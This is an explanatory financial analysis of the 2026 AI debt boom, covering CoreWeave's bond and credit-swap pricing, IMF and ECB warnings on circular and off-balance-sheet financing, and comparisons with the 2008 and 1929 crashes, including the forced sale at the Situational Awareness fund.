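CoreWeave was the AI company whose debt worried investors most. It planned capital spending of $37 billion to $39 billion in 2026, about three times its expected revenue, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026). It had to borrow much of the difference.

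EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026) put CoreWeave's total debt at $35.6 billion on June 30, while Blake's *CoreWeave Debt Hits $51B, Nasdaq Drops 2.1%* (2026) put it above $51 billion in mid-October. New borrowing probably explains only part of this gap of more than $15 billion, because CoreWeave's free cash flow in the third quarter was about −$7.5 billion, according to Global Data Center Hub's *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (2026). The higher figure may also include leases.

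In April CoreWeave sold $2.75 billion of bonds paying 9.75% interest. On October 14 they traded at 81 cents on the dollar, which gave buyers a yield of more than 15%, according to MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026). The yield on a CoreWeave bond due in October 2031 briefly passed 16% that week, and its shares fell more than 25% in the five trading days to October 16, according to EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026). Most of that drop came on October 14, when the shares lost 15.5%.

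No single piece of news explains the October 14 fall. Phillips and Peck (2026) wrote in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market* that rising government bond yields might have contributed. But those yields fell back by the end of the day, apparently because nervous investors bought government bonds for safety.

Credit default swaps were also getting more expensive. The buyer of a swap pays a yearly fee, and the seller covers the loss if the borrower defaults. Five-year protection on CoreWeave's debt cost 881 basis points a year on October 12, up from 547 at the end of June, MarketWatch reported. A basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point, so insuring $10 million of debt cost $881,000 a year.

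On the common assumption that creditors recover 40% of their money after a default, that price implies about a 52% chance of default within five years, up from 37% in June. The real chance was probably lower, because sellers of swaps also charge for taking the risk.

The danger for CoreWeave was having to replace old debt at such rates. "You can't refinance it at 15%," David Royal, chief investment officer of the financial company Thrivent, told MarketWatch. Net interest already equaled 23% of CoreWeave's revenue in the third quarter. At 15%, interest on $35.6 billion of debt would be about $5.3 billion a year, or 40% of its expected 2026 revenue.

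### The case for CoreWeave

CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told employees that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology companies. He argued that signed contracts would more than cover the company's debts. By November this contract backlog was worth about $132.5 billion, or 2.6 to 3.7 times the company's debt, depending on which debt figure is right.

But a backlog is future revenue, and CoreWeave had to build many of the data centers before it could collect it, then pay for electricity and staff. Its customers also had to remain able to pay, and OpenAI, one of the largest, was losing money.

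Nvidia's Jensen Huang said that CoreWeave was getting stronger and, according to Ma, that "their cost of capital is actually decreasing." That was wrong for its unsecured bonds, whose yields had risen by more than half since June. It could have been true of loans secured by chips and customer contracts, because those lenders care more about whether the customer will pay.

Goldman Sachs's advice to buy the shares was also weaker support than it seemed. The bank cut its price target the same day, and shares can be a good bet even in a company that might default. Shareholders can lose only what they paid but can gain several times as much, while bondholders get at most the interest and the face value.

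Dan Greenhaus, a strategist at Solus Alternative Asset Management, made a better argument on CNBC. He said investors had mainly sold CoreWeave's unsecured debt, one of the riskiest investments in the AI boom, while demand for chips remained strong. He did not think the debt's fall meant a general bust was close. But he said that if interest rates kept rising, riskier AI companies could not finance themselves forever.

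CoreWeave's third-quarter results supported both sides. Revenue rose 168% to $3.66 billion, but the company lost $709 million after $846 million of net interest expense. The company ruled out new unsecured debt for now, and one analyst called it "a structurally challenged business" (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*).

Customers provided some of the money instead. They paid CoreWeave $2.1 billion in advance during the quarter, more than its operating cash flow, and the company expected $9 billion in prepayments, Global Data Center Hub reported. The prepayments let CoreWeave keep building, but they also made it more vulnerable if a customer failed, because it would lose both revenue and funding.

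### Was it the "subprime tranche"?

Gil Luria, head of technology research at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, called companies like CoreWeave the "subprime tranche of the AI trade", according to Blake. "Subprime" refers to risky borrowers, and "tranche" here means a layer of debt that takes losses early.

CoreWeave resembled both. S&P rated it in the B category, below investment grade, and an Edward Jones analyst told MarketWatch that its bonds traded more like CCC-rated bonds, a lower grade. Its unsecured bondholders would also be repaid after lenders with a claim on its chips. In 2024, for example, it arranged a $7.5 billion loan secured by chips from a group led by the investment firms Blackstone and Magnetar.

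The worst losses in 2008 came from securities that investors had thought were almost as safe as government debt. CoreWeave's bonds, by contrast, had junk ratings from the start and paid 9.75% because investors knew they were risky. Banks do sell tranched securities backed by data-center rents, but in 2025 that market was worth only tens of billions of dollars.

CoreWeave's debt was also small, equal to about 3% to 4% of subprime mortgages in 2007. The financial system could therefore absorb even a total loss, unless it brought down many other borrowers.

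In mid-October there was little sign of a crisis like 2008. Investors wanted only 3.16 percentage points more yield on junk bonds as a whole than on government bonds. For CCC bonds, the gap had risen from 9.04 points in early May to 12.67, but Stephanie Link, an investment strategist at Hightower Advisors, told MarketWatch that the trouble was mostly "contained" to the weakest companies.

Calm markets are weak evidence of safety, though. The extra yield on junk bonds was even lower in June 2007, about 2.4 percentage points, just before two Bear Stearns mortgage funds collapsed. That March, Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke had told Congress that the subprime problem seemed likely to be contained.

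### The IMF's $650 billion

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) published its *Global Financial Stability Report* on October 13, the day before the main US indexes began to fall. In it, the IMF reviewed 14 circular deals that AI companies had made since 2023. According to a summary on the IMF's blog, *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks* (Vamvakidis and Wu, 2026), the deals involved about $300 billion of equity investment and $650 billion of debt in exchange for $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue.

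Shareholders lose money before lenders do. Equity made up 32% of the $950 billion, so if all the money went into assets, those assets could lose almost a third of their value before the lenders as a group lost anything. The bank in the earlier example could survive only a loss of less than 4%.

But in a circular deal, the equity loses value when lenders most need its protection. If an AI developer can't pay for the computing power it has ordered, its supplier loses expected revenue and its stake in the developer falls in value. The $650 billion of debt is then less secure. The average also doesn't show how much equity each deal had, and some may have had very little.

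The IMF became more worried during 2026. In April it said that the effect of circular financing on financial stability "appears modest currently". By October, a fall in AI shares was one of the three main risks in its report. The IMF said these risks would not necessarily threaten the financial system by themselves but could do so if existing weaknesses amplified them, according to *IMF呼吁采取行动防范三大金融稳定风险*, a report by China's Xinhua news agency (耿 and 刘, 2026).

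### The ECB's $4 trillion

The European Central Bank (ECB) found that, in the second quarter of 2026, eight companies had more than $4 trillion in obligations that they do not record as debt, much more than the liabilities on their balance sheets (Lichtenberg, 2026, *European Central Bank sees 'historical parallels with the dotcom and subprime bubbles'*). The companies were Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle, Broadcom and Anthropic. The Federal Reserve used a different method and counted more than $3 trillion of such obligations at seven big technology companies.

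A typical arrangement works as follows:

1. A technology company and an investment firm set up a separate company to build a data center. The technology company usually takes a minority stake.
2. The technology company signs a long lease or promises to buy computing capacity. It may also guarantee part of the building's future value.
3. The separate company borrows the construction money from bond investors, banks or private credit funds, which are investment funds that make loans. The promised payments make them willing to lend.
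4. Under US accounting rules, the technology company doesn't record the lease as a liability until it starts using the data center.

*Financing the AI infrastructure boom* (2026), from the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes most of this structure. Meta used a version of it for Hyperion, its $27 billion data center in Louisiana. The investment firm Blue Owl owned 80% of the joint venture, whose debt stayed off Meta's balance sheet.

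Only part of the ECB's $4 trillion total is borrowed money. In early 2026 the business school IESE put hyperscalers' off-balance-sheet financing at only about $65 billion. The ECB's total also includes promises to pay for things the companies have yet to receive. Some of these may be promises to one another, such as Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power from cloud companies, so the group may owe outsiders less than $4 trillion. A company can also sometimes renegotiate a purchase contract, which is much harder to do with a bond.

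Still, the comparison with 2008 is reasonable. Before the crisis, Citigroup set up separate investment vehicles whose assets and debts did not appear in its accounts. The vehicles relied on short-term borrowing, and after investors stopped renewing it, Citigroup had to take $49 billion of the vehicles' assets onto its own books in December 2007.

Leases and long-term bonds would cause problems more slowly. In the ECB's bad scenario, earnings disappoint and the debt gradually appears on balance sheets, which hurts companies' credit ratings. Hyperscalers were often rated AA− or higher, but the ECB warned that rating agencies might be relying on assumptions about future revenue that would prove wrong. If so, cautious investors could be unpleasantly surprised, as they were in 2008, though a bondholder loses far less when a bond is downgraded from AA to A than when a CDO becomes worthless.

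*The debt financing of AI and its implications for financial stability*, by Puga and five ECB colleagues (2026), also points to the risk of loans outlasting the equipment they paid for. That risk is arguably greater than it was with housing, because chips, unlike most houses, go out of date.

### Who would take the losses?

Bond investors were the hyperscalers' main source of outside money. According to IESE, AI debt made up about 15% of the US investment-grade market, so people who owned ordinary bond funds probably held some of it. Insurers and private credit funds held more of the off-balance-sheet debt. BIS officials said this debt was tying both groups more closely to the hyperscalers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026).

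| Lender | Main exposure | What could force it to sell or stop lending |
|---|---|---|
| Bond funds | Hyperscalers' bonds and some neoclouds' junk bonds | Withdrawals by their own investors |
| Insurers and pension funds | Long-term private loans and bonds | Demands for cash on their derivatives |
| Private credit funds | Loans to data-center owners and neoclouds | Borrowers drawing on credit lines, or investors withdrawing money |
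| Banks | Some direct loans, plus loans to funds | Losses at the funds they lend to |

The economist Torsten Slok argued that this funding is safer than the funding of 2008. A pension fund doesn't have to pay most of its members for decades, so it can wait for a 20-year data center to earn back its cost, while a bank's depositors can withdraw their money overnight. Slok (2026) cites research finding that insurers tend to steady prices in a downturn. He works for Apollo, a large private lender, so he has an interest in this view, but his point about sudden withdrawals is correct.

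The argument works better for buildings than for chips, since patience doesn't help a lender whose collateral has gone out of date.

Long-term investors can also need cash suddenly. Vamvakidis and Wu noted that pension funds and insurers had bought more derivatives and more assets that are hard to sell, and relied on many of the same asset managers. If a fall in prices made them all raise cash at once, they would probably sell shares and government bonds, because they could sell those quickly. Losses on data centers could then lower the prices of assets unrelated to AI.

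The ECB tested how a severe shock to private credit would affect euro-area institutions. In the test, direct losses were limited, but insurers and pension funds lost more as prices fell in other markets, according to the Financial Times' *ECB says private-credit fuelled AI boom poses risk to financial system*.

Banks looked much safer than in 2008. The ECB's *Financial Stability Review* (2026) judged that a fall in AI assets would not directly cause material losses at euro-area banks and that these banks had plenty of capital and cash, but it warned that losses could reach them through other financial firms. In the IMF's global stress test, banks with 22% of the world's banking assets ended up with less capital than regulators require, up from 18% a year earlier. That test covered a broad economic shock, so it doesn't measure banks' losses from AI.

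### Burry and the value of the collateral

In 2005 the investor Michael Burry noticed that many subprime loans had low introductory interest rates that would rise after about two years. The borrowers would then need to refinance, which they could do only while house prices kept rising. He bet against mortgage bonds by buying credit default swaps on them. The bet made him famous and earned him a fortune in 2007.

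Burry's November 2025 argument against AI companies is also about assets losing value. He estimated that large technology companies would understate depreciation, the yearly loss in value of their equipment, by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028 because they overestimated how long their chips would last.

How quickly chips lose value matters to lenders too. A company that writes off a $30,000 chip evenly over six years still values it at $15,000 after three. If newer chips have made it obsolete by then, a lender who seizes it from a bankrupt borrower can sell it for very little. US house prices fell by roughly 30% on average in the housing crash and later recovered, but an old chip won't regain its value.

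But lenders know that chips age, and they often require borrowers to repay chip-backed loans within about five years. Burry's estimate is also about profits at companies most of which could absorb the losses if they were wrong about how long their chips will last. It is relevant to a credit crisis only for weaker companies, which need income from the chips to repay their loans.

Ma lists Burry's 2025 bets among the warnings that came before further record highs. Those highs don't refute the argument, since Burry was early on housing too. He paid for his swaps for about two years before they became profitable, and some of his investors tried to withdraw their money.

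### What would a bust cost the economy?

The US economy depended less on data centers than the size of the spending suggests. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building them had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Most of the money paid for imports, which add to output in other countries. Furman estimated that data center construction and the stock market boom had together raised US GDP by about 0.6%.

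If both gains disappeared, output would be about $200 billion a year lower. Output fell about 4% in the recession of 2007–09, almost seven times as much.

A bust could cost the economy more than the boom had added, because share prices could fall further than AI had raised them. US shares were worth more than 220% of GDP in October, or about $72 trillion. Suppose they fell 20%, and US households bore two-thirds of the loss and cut their spending by two or three cents for each dollar they lost. Spending would fall by $190 billion to $290 billion a year, or 0.6% to 0.9% of GDP. If shares fell by half, as the S&P 500 did after 2000, spending would fall by 1.5% to 2.2% of GDP. An end to data-center building would add about 0.3% of GDP to the drop in either case.

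These figures are rough, and the higher ones may be too pessimistic, judging by the 2001 recession, when output fell by less than 0.5% although shareholders lost trillions of dollars. But the Federal Reserve cut its interest rate from 6.5% to 1.75% that year. In 2026 it was raising rates to fight inflation, and Vamvakidis and Wu warned that governments and central banks had much less room to help than in the past.

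Even a fall as large as the one after 2000 would therefore probably cost less than the 2008 crisis, as long as banks kept lending to everyone else.

### Which links of the 2008 chain were present?

| What happened in 2008 | AI debt in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Borrowers could pay only if they could refinance | Present at neoclouds, mostly missing at hyperscalers |
| Large obligations did not appear in company accounts | Present |
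| Banks turned risky loans into triple-A securities | Mostly missing, though some high ratings depended on optimistic forecasts |
| Banks with thin capital owned the debt | Mostly missing for direct loans, unknown for loans to funds |
| Lenders could withdraw overnight | Mostly missing for data-center debt, unknown for the funds that held it |
| Forced sales spread losses to other assets | Possible through insurers, pension funds and private credit funds |

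AI debt lacks the links that made the 2008 crisis so sudden, so losses would probably emerge over several years, as leases began and loans came due. That would give banks more time to raise capital, but it could leave investors unsure for years about who had lost money. The most useful missing figure is how much banks had lent to private credit funds with data-center loans as collateral. If that amount was large, a fall in the value of the data-center loans could lead banks to demand repayment and force the funds to sell assets.

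## Were investors borrowing as they did in 1929?

Investors in 2026 had borrowed far less, relative to the value of their shares, than investors in 1929. But the usual figures leave out some of the riskiest borrowing, by hedge funds. One large AI fund nearly collapsed in July 2026 in much the same way as speculators did in 1929.

### The crash of 1929

The Dow rose from 64 in August 1921 to 381 on September 3, 1929, and more than half of that gain came after the start of 1928. It lost 12.8% on Monday, October 28, and another 11.7% the next day. (The Nasdaq Composite's worst one-day loss in autumn 2026 was 5.5%.) By November 13 the Dow was 48% below its peak. It then rose by almost half before falling to 41 in July 1932, 89% below the peak. It did not regain its 1929 high until 1954.

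Many people bought shares with money borrowed from their stockbrokers, who borrowed it from banks and other lenders. These brokers' loans grew from $4.4 billion at the start of 1928 to $8.5 billion on October 1, 1929, about a tenth of the value of all shares on the New York Stock Exchange. More than half came from lenders other than banks, such as industrial companies with spare cash, and most lenders could demand repayment within a day.

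Suppose an investor puts up $25, borrows $75 and buys $100 of shares. If the shares rise 25%, the investor's $25 doubles. If they fall 25%, the investor loses the whole $25, because the shares are then worth only the $75 owed.

The broker won't wait that long, because any further fall would be the broker's loss. After a 10% fall the shares are worth $90 and the investor's stake is $15, or 17% of their value. To get the stake back to 25%, the investor has to pay in $7.50 or sell $30 of shares, a third of the total. The broker's demand for this money is called a margin call, and if the investor can't pay, the broker sells the shares. When many investors get margin calls at once, the resulting sales push prices down and cause more calls.

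Brokers' loans fell 29% during October 1929, and by the end of November they had fallen by more than half. Forced selling therefore explains the speed of the autumn crash much better than it explains the long slide to 1932, most of which came later, as banks failed and output collapsed.

### Was 1929 a bubble at all?

Economic historians still disagree about whether shares were too expensive in 1929. CAPE was 33 then, lower than in October 2026. The economist Irving Fisher has long been mocked for saying in October 1929 that share prices had reached "a permanently high plateau".

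Ellen McGrattan and Edward Prescott (2004), in *The 1929 Stock Market*, argued that Fisher was right about the value of shares. They estimated what companies' capital was worth, including intangible capital such as patents and know-how. Nobody measures intangible capital directly, so they inferred it from profits, attributing to it whatever companies earned beyond the normal return on their buildings and machines. They found that even at the peak, shares cost less than the capital behind them. But if the profits of 1929 were unusually high, this method overstates the capital. The 2026 dispute over profit margins is similarly about whether profits are unusually high.

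Peter Rappoport and Eugene White (1993), in *Was There a Bubble in the 1929 Stock Market?*, used the extra interest on brokers' loans as a rough measure of how much lenders feared a crash. The loans were backed by shares, so lenders would lose money only if the shares quickly fell below the value of the loan. The extra interest rose sharply in 1928 and 1929, although brokers were by then often asking buyers to put up 40% or 50% of the price, which should have made the loans safer. Rappoport and White took this as evidence of a bubble. However, the Federal Reserve was also pressing banks not to lend to speculators, which would have raised the rate anyway, and lenders can fear a crash even when shares are fairly priced.

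Bradford De Long and Andrei Shleifer (1991) found evidence that is harder to explain away. In the summer of 1929, funds that owned only other companies' shares sold for about 50% more than those shares were worth, so buyers of these funds, at least, were paying too much.

If McGrattan and Prescott are right, the comparison with 1929 is more worrying, because it would mean forced selling can crash a reasonably priced market. Investors who thought 19 times expected earnings was a fair price in October 2026 would still have needed to know how much other investors had borrowed.

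### Dalio's warning

Ray Dalio, founder of the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, made the best-known comparison with 1929. In an August interview, he said he saw the "classic signs" of a bubble and likened the market to those of 1929 and 2000 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Ray Dalio on the AI bubble nearing 1929, 2000 levels*). He agreed with the investor Jeremy Grantham that it was the biggest investment bubble in American history.

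Dalio starts from the idea that "wealth is not the same as money." A company can raise $50 million at a $1 billion valuation, making its founder a billionaire on paper although nobody has paid $1 billion. To spend that wealth, the founder has to sell shares to someone who has money.

Borrowing makes a fall in prices more dangerous. In Dalio's example, someone buys a $100 stake in an AI company and borrows against it. Then many owners need cash at the same time, and the price falls to $25. If the loan was for $50, the owner still owes $25 after selling the stake.

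Every market always has a gap between wealth and money, so the gap alone doesn't show that 2026 was like 1929. The comparison depends on how many owners might need cash at the same time. Dalio pointed to inexperienced investors making bets with borrowed money. He named rising interest rates and a large supply of new shares as the two main things that end bubbles, both of which were present by autumn.

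In September, Dalio said AI would greatly raise productivity but was also "a bubble that is going to have devastating effects on many people" (Pringle, 2026, *Bulls and doomers are both right on AI, says Ray Dalio*).

### Borrowing in 2026

Margin debt, the money investors owe their brokers for shares, is the modern equivalent of brokers' loans. It reached a record $1.5 trillion in June 2026 and was $1.48 trillion in September, according to figures from the brokers' regulator, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), cited in EconoTimes' *U.S. Margin Debt Growth Slows to 31.4% but Stays Near Record* (2026). It had fallen to $1.448 trillion by October, according to Mark's *Wall Street is loaded up on margin debt* (2026).

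| | Brokers' loans, 1929 | Margin debt, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount before the selling | $8.5 billion | $1.48 trillion |
| Relative to the value of shares | about 10% | about 2% |
| Relative to US GDP | about 8% | about 4.5% |
| Change during October | −29% | −2% |

Margin debt changed little in October 2026, which suggests that few ordinary investors had to sell that month. FINRA usually publishes its figures about three weeks after a month ends, so in early December nobody yet knew how much margin debt had fallen in November, when the selling was much heavier.

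Prices can fall a long way even when borrowing is low. In early 2000 margin debt was also about 2% of the value of US shares, and the Nasdaq Composite then fell 78%.

Some analysts worried more about how quickly the debt had grown. Margin debt in May 2026 was 53.7% higher than a year earlier, the fourth-fastest growth since 1998 in a Bank of America ranking reported by EconoTimes. It had grown faster only in 2000, 2007 and 2021, and share prices fell after each. The bank's strategist Paul Ciana said earlier market peaks came as borrowing slowed after extreme growth. By September growth had slowed to 31.4%, mainly because margin debt had already risen fast in the summer of 2025, which raised the year-earlier figure used in the comparison. Investors had barely begun to repay their loans.

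Leveraged exchange-traded funds (ETFs) let small investors take larger risks without a margin account. A typical one aims to double each day's gain or loss on a share or an index. If investors put in $100, the fund holds $200 of exposure. After a 10% fall, it has $180 of exposure but only $80 of investors' money. To get back to double the investors' money, it has to sell $20 of exposure. These funds all sell after a fall and buy after a rise, which makes both moves larger. If the share then regains its old price, the investors have only about $98, because the fund sold after the fall.

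South Korea's crash in late July showed how badly borrowing can hurt investors. Leveraged ETFs tied to the chipmakers Samsung and SK Hynix had begun trading in April. The country's main share index fell more than 20% within 48 hours, then rose 25% from its low and ended the week almost unchanged, according to 龙's *“AI股神爆仓”和“韩股史诗级崩盘”*, a report on Deutsche Bank research. Investors whose brokers had sold their shares at the low missed the recovery. More than 3% of Korean adults reportedly received margin calls in two weeks, though Deutsche Bank treated that figure as unconfirmed.

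### The Situational Awareness fund

That same week, a fund run by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher in his mid-20s, had to sell most of its shares. Aschenbrenner became famous in 2024 for *Situational Awareness*, a long essay predicting superhuman AI by about 2030, and named the fund after it. The fund bought shares in chipmakers, data-center companies and their suppliers, and by June 2026 it had gained more than 1,000%.

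*How Leopold Aschenbrenner built a $45 billion AI hedge fund* (Son, 2026) reports that the fund's leverage reached as much as 400%. If that means $4 of shares for each $1 of investors' money, the fund was in the same position as the buyer with $25 and a $75 loan, and a 25% fall in its shares would have wiped it out. Its main holdings fell steeply in July, and its banks made margin calls.

Aschenbrenner couldn't raise enough cash and sold shares at a discount to Citadel, Ken Griffin's investment firm. *Citadel Buys Situational Awareness’s Stock Portfolio After Big Losses in AI* (Zuckerman, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026) reports that Citadel took only the part of the portfolio that his fund had bought with borrowed money. Deutsche Bank put the forced sale at $16 billion.

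Son wrote that the fund's assets fell from $45 billion to about $10 billion, but Zuckerman and colleagues put them at "well over $20 billion" before the sale, perhaps because they left out what the fund had borrowed. The $35 billion drop overstates the fund's loss, since part of it came from selling shares to repay loans.

The sale to a single buyer probably spared other investors a further price shock. Gryc (2026), in *Situational Awareness and the Impending Market Volatility*, argued that sales on the open market would have caused one. AI shares rose when the news came out. Gryc also warned against treating the purchase as a sign of confidence in AI, because Citadel might have wanted the shares for other reasons, such as closing bets against them. On October 24, 1929, a group of New York bankers tried to calm the market by buying shares. That worked for two days, but the selling came from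 far more investors than one troubled fund.

The fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% for the year at the end of September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026). It must therefore have gained about 440% in the first half.

Cassidy (2026) wrote in *What Does the Humbling of Leopold Aschenbrenner Mean for the A.I. Bubble?* that the episode suggested the boom was near the point where "mania" turns into "distress". These are two of the five stages in the economic historian Charles Kindleberger's account of financial manias. In the distress stage, investors who have borrowed too much get into trouble. The S&P 500 set more records over the next two months, so the stages are of little use for timing the end of a boom.

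### Betting again, with options

In September Aschenbrenner bet on many of the same companies again, this time with options. A call option gives its owner the right to buy a share at a fixed price until a certain date. Suppose the fund paid $15 for the right to buy a CoreWeave share at $95. If the share rises to $130, the option is worth at least $35. If the share falls to $60, the fund doesn't use the option and loses the $15. It can't lose more than that, and because it has borrowed nothing, no bank can make a margin call.

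But the option buyer can easily lose the whole $15. If the share fell to $60, someone who had bought it at $95 would have lost 37% and could still wait for a recovery, while the option buyer could wait only until the option expired.

By mid-October the seven investments known to be in the fund had fallen an average of 18.3% since September 8, according to 鲍. A CoreWeave option like the one in the example, expiring in November, had dropped from as much as $18 to about $1. The fund's own loss depended on how much it had spent on options, so it could have been much more or less than 18.3%.

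Options can also force someone other than their buyer to sell shares. A bank that sells a call option usually buys some of the shares to avoid losing money if the price rises. When the price falls, the option becomes less likely to pay out, so the bank needs fewer shares and sells some. 鲍 reported that such sales added to the October fall.

### Did hedge funds have to sell in October?

UBS trader Torsten Sippel thought the week to October 16 looked very much like the July episode. Hedge funds were cutting back crowded positions (bets that many of them shared) without giving up on the market as a whole. Sippel called this "de-grossing" rather than "de-risking", according to 董, in *瑞银交易台：上周美股走势与“AI股神爆仓”那次非常像*.

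The term comes from the way hedge funds measure their bets. Suppose a fund with $100 of investors' money owns $150 of AI shares and has bet against $100 of other shares. Its gross exposure is $250 and its net exposure is $50. If the AI shares fall 10% and the others rise 5%, the fund loses $20, a fifth of its money, even if the market as a whole hasn't moved. The fund de-grosses by selling AI shares and closing its bets against the others.

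That week memory-chip shares fell 16% and shares in makers of household staples rose 5%, so a fund that owned the chip shares and had shorted the staples lost on both. Hedge funds' net exposure was lower than it had been for 70% of the past five years, but their gross exposure was still in the top tenth of readings for that period, so they could have been forced to sell much more.

Several kinds of evidence could help separate forced selling from a real change in AI companies' prospects.

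| Evidence | Forced selling | Worse prospects for AI | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders and results | Stay strong | Weaken | TSMC and ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, reported strong results |
| Bets against shares | Funds close them | Funds add to them | Funds added some |
| AI companies' debt | Changes little | Loses value | CoreWeave's bonds fell sharply |
| Prices afterward | Recover when the selling ends | Stay low | Rebounded on October 19, then fell much further in November |

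The rebound and the strong results support Sippel's view, but the bets against shares support it less clearly. According to Goldman Sachs data cited by 鲍, hedge funds placed about one dollar of new bets against shares for every three dollars of shares they sold. Funds that only wanted to shrink their positions would have been closing such bets.

The strongest evidence against the UBS explanation is the cost of insuring CoreWeave's debt, which had been rising since June. Crowded bets on shares can't easily account for that. Sippel acknowledged in his own note that investors had begun to doubt whether AI companies could finance their next round of building. Most likely, worry about financing started the selling and crowded positions made it worse. The November losses don't show which explanation is right, because by then investors had new reasons to sell, including the election and the reported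 inquiry into Nvidia's accounting.

### What had changed since 1929

In 1929 no law limited how much a buyer of shares could borrow. In 1934 Congress gave the Federal Reserve the power to set a limit, and since 1974 buyers have generally had to put up at least half the price. An investor who borrows $50 to buy $100 of shares normally doesn't get a margin call until the shares have fallen by a third.

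Hedge funds can get around this rule with total return swaps, which Aschenbrenner used before July. In a swap, a bank buys the shares and passes the gains and losses to the fund, which deposits only part of the shares' value. FINRA's margin debt excludes these deals, so the 2% figure understates total borrowing against shares. In 2021 the investment firm Archegos used swaps to build huge positions that its banks didn't fully know about, and its collapse cost them more than $10 billion.

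Deposit insurance offers more complete protection. About 9,000 US banks failed between 1930 and 1933, many of them after customers rushed to withdraw their savings. Since 1934 the government has insured deposits, now up to $250,000 per customer at each bank, so most households have no reason to withdraw their money when share prices fall. Companies with deposits above the limit still have a reason to, as the run on Silicon Valley Bank showed in 2023.

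The United States already had a central bank in 1929, the Federal Reserve, and at first it responded well to the crash. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York lent freely to the city's banks, which took over about $1 billion of brokers' loans from lenders who wanted their money back. Its worst mistakes came later, when the Federal Reserve let thousands of banks fail and raised interest rates in 1931 to protect the dollar's link to gold.

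That link is gone, and the Federal Reserve has since shown that it can contain a crash. On October 19, 1987, the Dow fell 22.6%, about as much as on the two worst days of 1929 combined. The Federal Reserve promised to lend to banks, no recession followed until 1990, and the Dow reached a new record within two years. The Federal Reserve can lend to troubled banks even while raising interest rates, as it was doing in 2026. It did both within two weeks in March 2023.

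## Were rising interest rates repeating 2022?

The rise in interest rates in 2026 only partly repeated 2022. Rates rose in both years, and higher rates reduce the value of almost any share. But rates rose much less in 2026, and the worst losses in AI shares came in November, when long-term rates were lower than at the end of September. Higher rates also made data centers more expensive to finance, a problem the largest technology companies hardly had in 2022.

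### The fall of 2022

US consumer prices rose 9.1% in the year to June 2022, the fastest inflation in four decades. Shortages left over from the pandemic and heavy government spending had pushed prices up, and Russia's invasion of Ukraine that February raised the cost of oil and food. After keeping its main interest rate near zero for two years, the Federal Reserve raised it seven times in 2022, by a total of 4.25 percentage points.

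The S&P 500 fell 25% between January 3 and October 12, 2022. The Nasdaq Composite fell 36% from its November 2021 peak to late December 2022. Profits didn't collapse, and analysts' earnings forecasts for the S&P 500 were slightly higher in October than in January, but the index's forward price-to-earnings ratio fell from about 21 to about 15.

Rising rates weren't the only cause of the 2022 crash. Meta's shares lost 64% that year, but its profit also fell 41% as advertising weakened and the company spent heavily on virtual reality. Owen Lamont counts 2021 as a bubble, so rising rates may have ended an existing bubble.

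Shares recovered before rates came down. The Federal Reserve kept raising its rate until July 2023, when it reached 5.25% to 5.5%, yet the Nasdaq Composite gained 43% that year. Inflation was falling by then, and the AI boom had begun. The S&P 500 set a new record in January 2024 and the Nasdaq Composite in February.

### Why higher rates hurt fast-growing companies most

A simple formula for the value of a share is:

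price = cash flow / (*r* − *g*)

The cash flow is what the company can pay its shareholders next year, *g* is how fast that amount grows each year, and *r* is the yearly return investors demand. Investors can earn the government bond yield with little risk, so they demand a higher return from shares to make up for the extra risk. When bond yields rise, *r* usually rises too.

Suppose a company will pay out $4 a share next year and its payments grow 4% a year. If investors want 8%, the share is worth $100 (4 ÷ 0.04). If they want 9%, it is worth $80 (4 ÷ 0.05). The loss is larger for a company that grows faster:

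| Yearly growth | Value at 8%, as a multiple of cash flow | Value at 9% | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.5 | 11.1 | 11% |
| 2% | 16.7 | 14.3 | 14% |
| 4% | 25 | 20 | 20% |
| 6% | 50 | 33.3 | 33% |

Fast-growing companies lose more because more of their value comes from payments far in the future. A payment of $100 due in one year loses less than 1% of its present value when *r* rises from 8% to 9%. The same payment due in 20 years loses 17%, because the higher rate compounds 20 times. Nvidia already earns large profits, so its shares should be less sensitive to interest rates than Anthropic's.

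The formula assumes that both the growth and the higher rate last forever, so it tends to exaggerate the effect of a rate rise. The yield on ten-year US government bonds rose about 2.4 percentage points in 2022. If *r* had risen by the same amount, from 8% to 10.4%, a company growing at 4% would have lost 37.5% of its value under the formula, but the S&P 500 lost 25%.

The effect on share prices also depends on why rates rise. If inflation goes up by one point and a company can raise its prices to match, *r* and *g* both rise by a point and the share keeps its value. The same can happen if yields rise because the economy is growing faster. Share prices fall most when investors demand a higher return after inflation and expect no extra growth.

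### Rates in autumn 2026

War with Iran had raised energy prices, and inflation was well above the Federal Reserve's 2% target. Consumer prices rose 3.7% in the year to September, according to government figures (EconoTimes, *US consumer prices rise 0.4% in October from prior month*, 2026). There was no 12-month figure for October because a government shutdown had interrupted data collection in October 2025 (Cameron, *Inflation report finds prices rose faster than expected before midterms*, 2026).

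The Federal Reserve kept its target rate at 3.5% to 3.75% in July (Federal Reserve, 2026). On September 16 it raised the target by a quarter point, its first increase since 2023. Of its 18 top officials, 12 expected one more increase in 2026 and four expected two (Irwin, 2026, *Fed raises rates a quarter point in first move of Warsh era*). On October 28 the Fed voted 10 to 2 to leave the rate unchanged, and both dissenters wanted to raise it (Gioino, 2026, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*).

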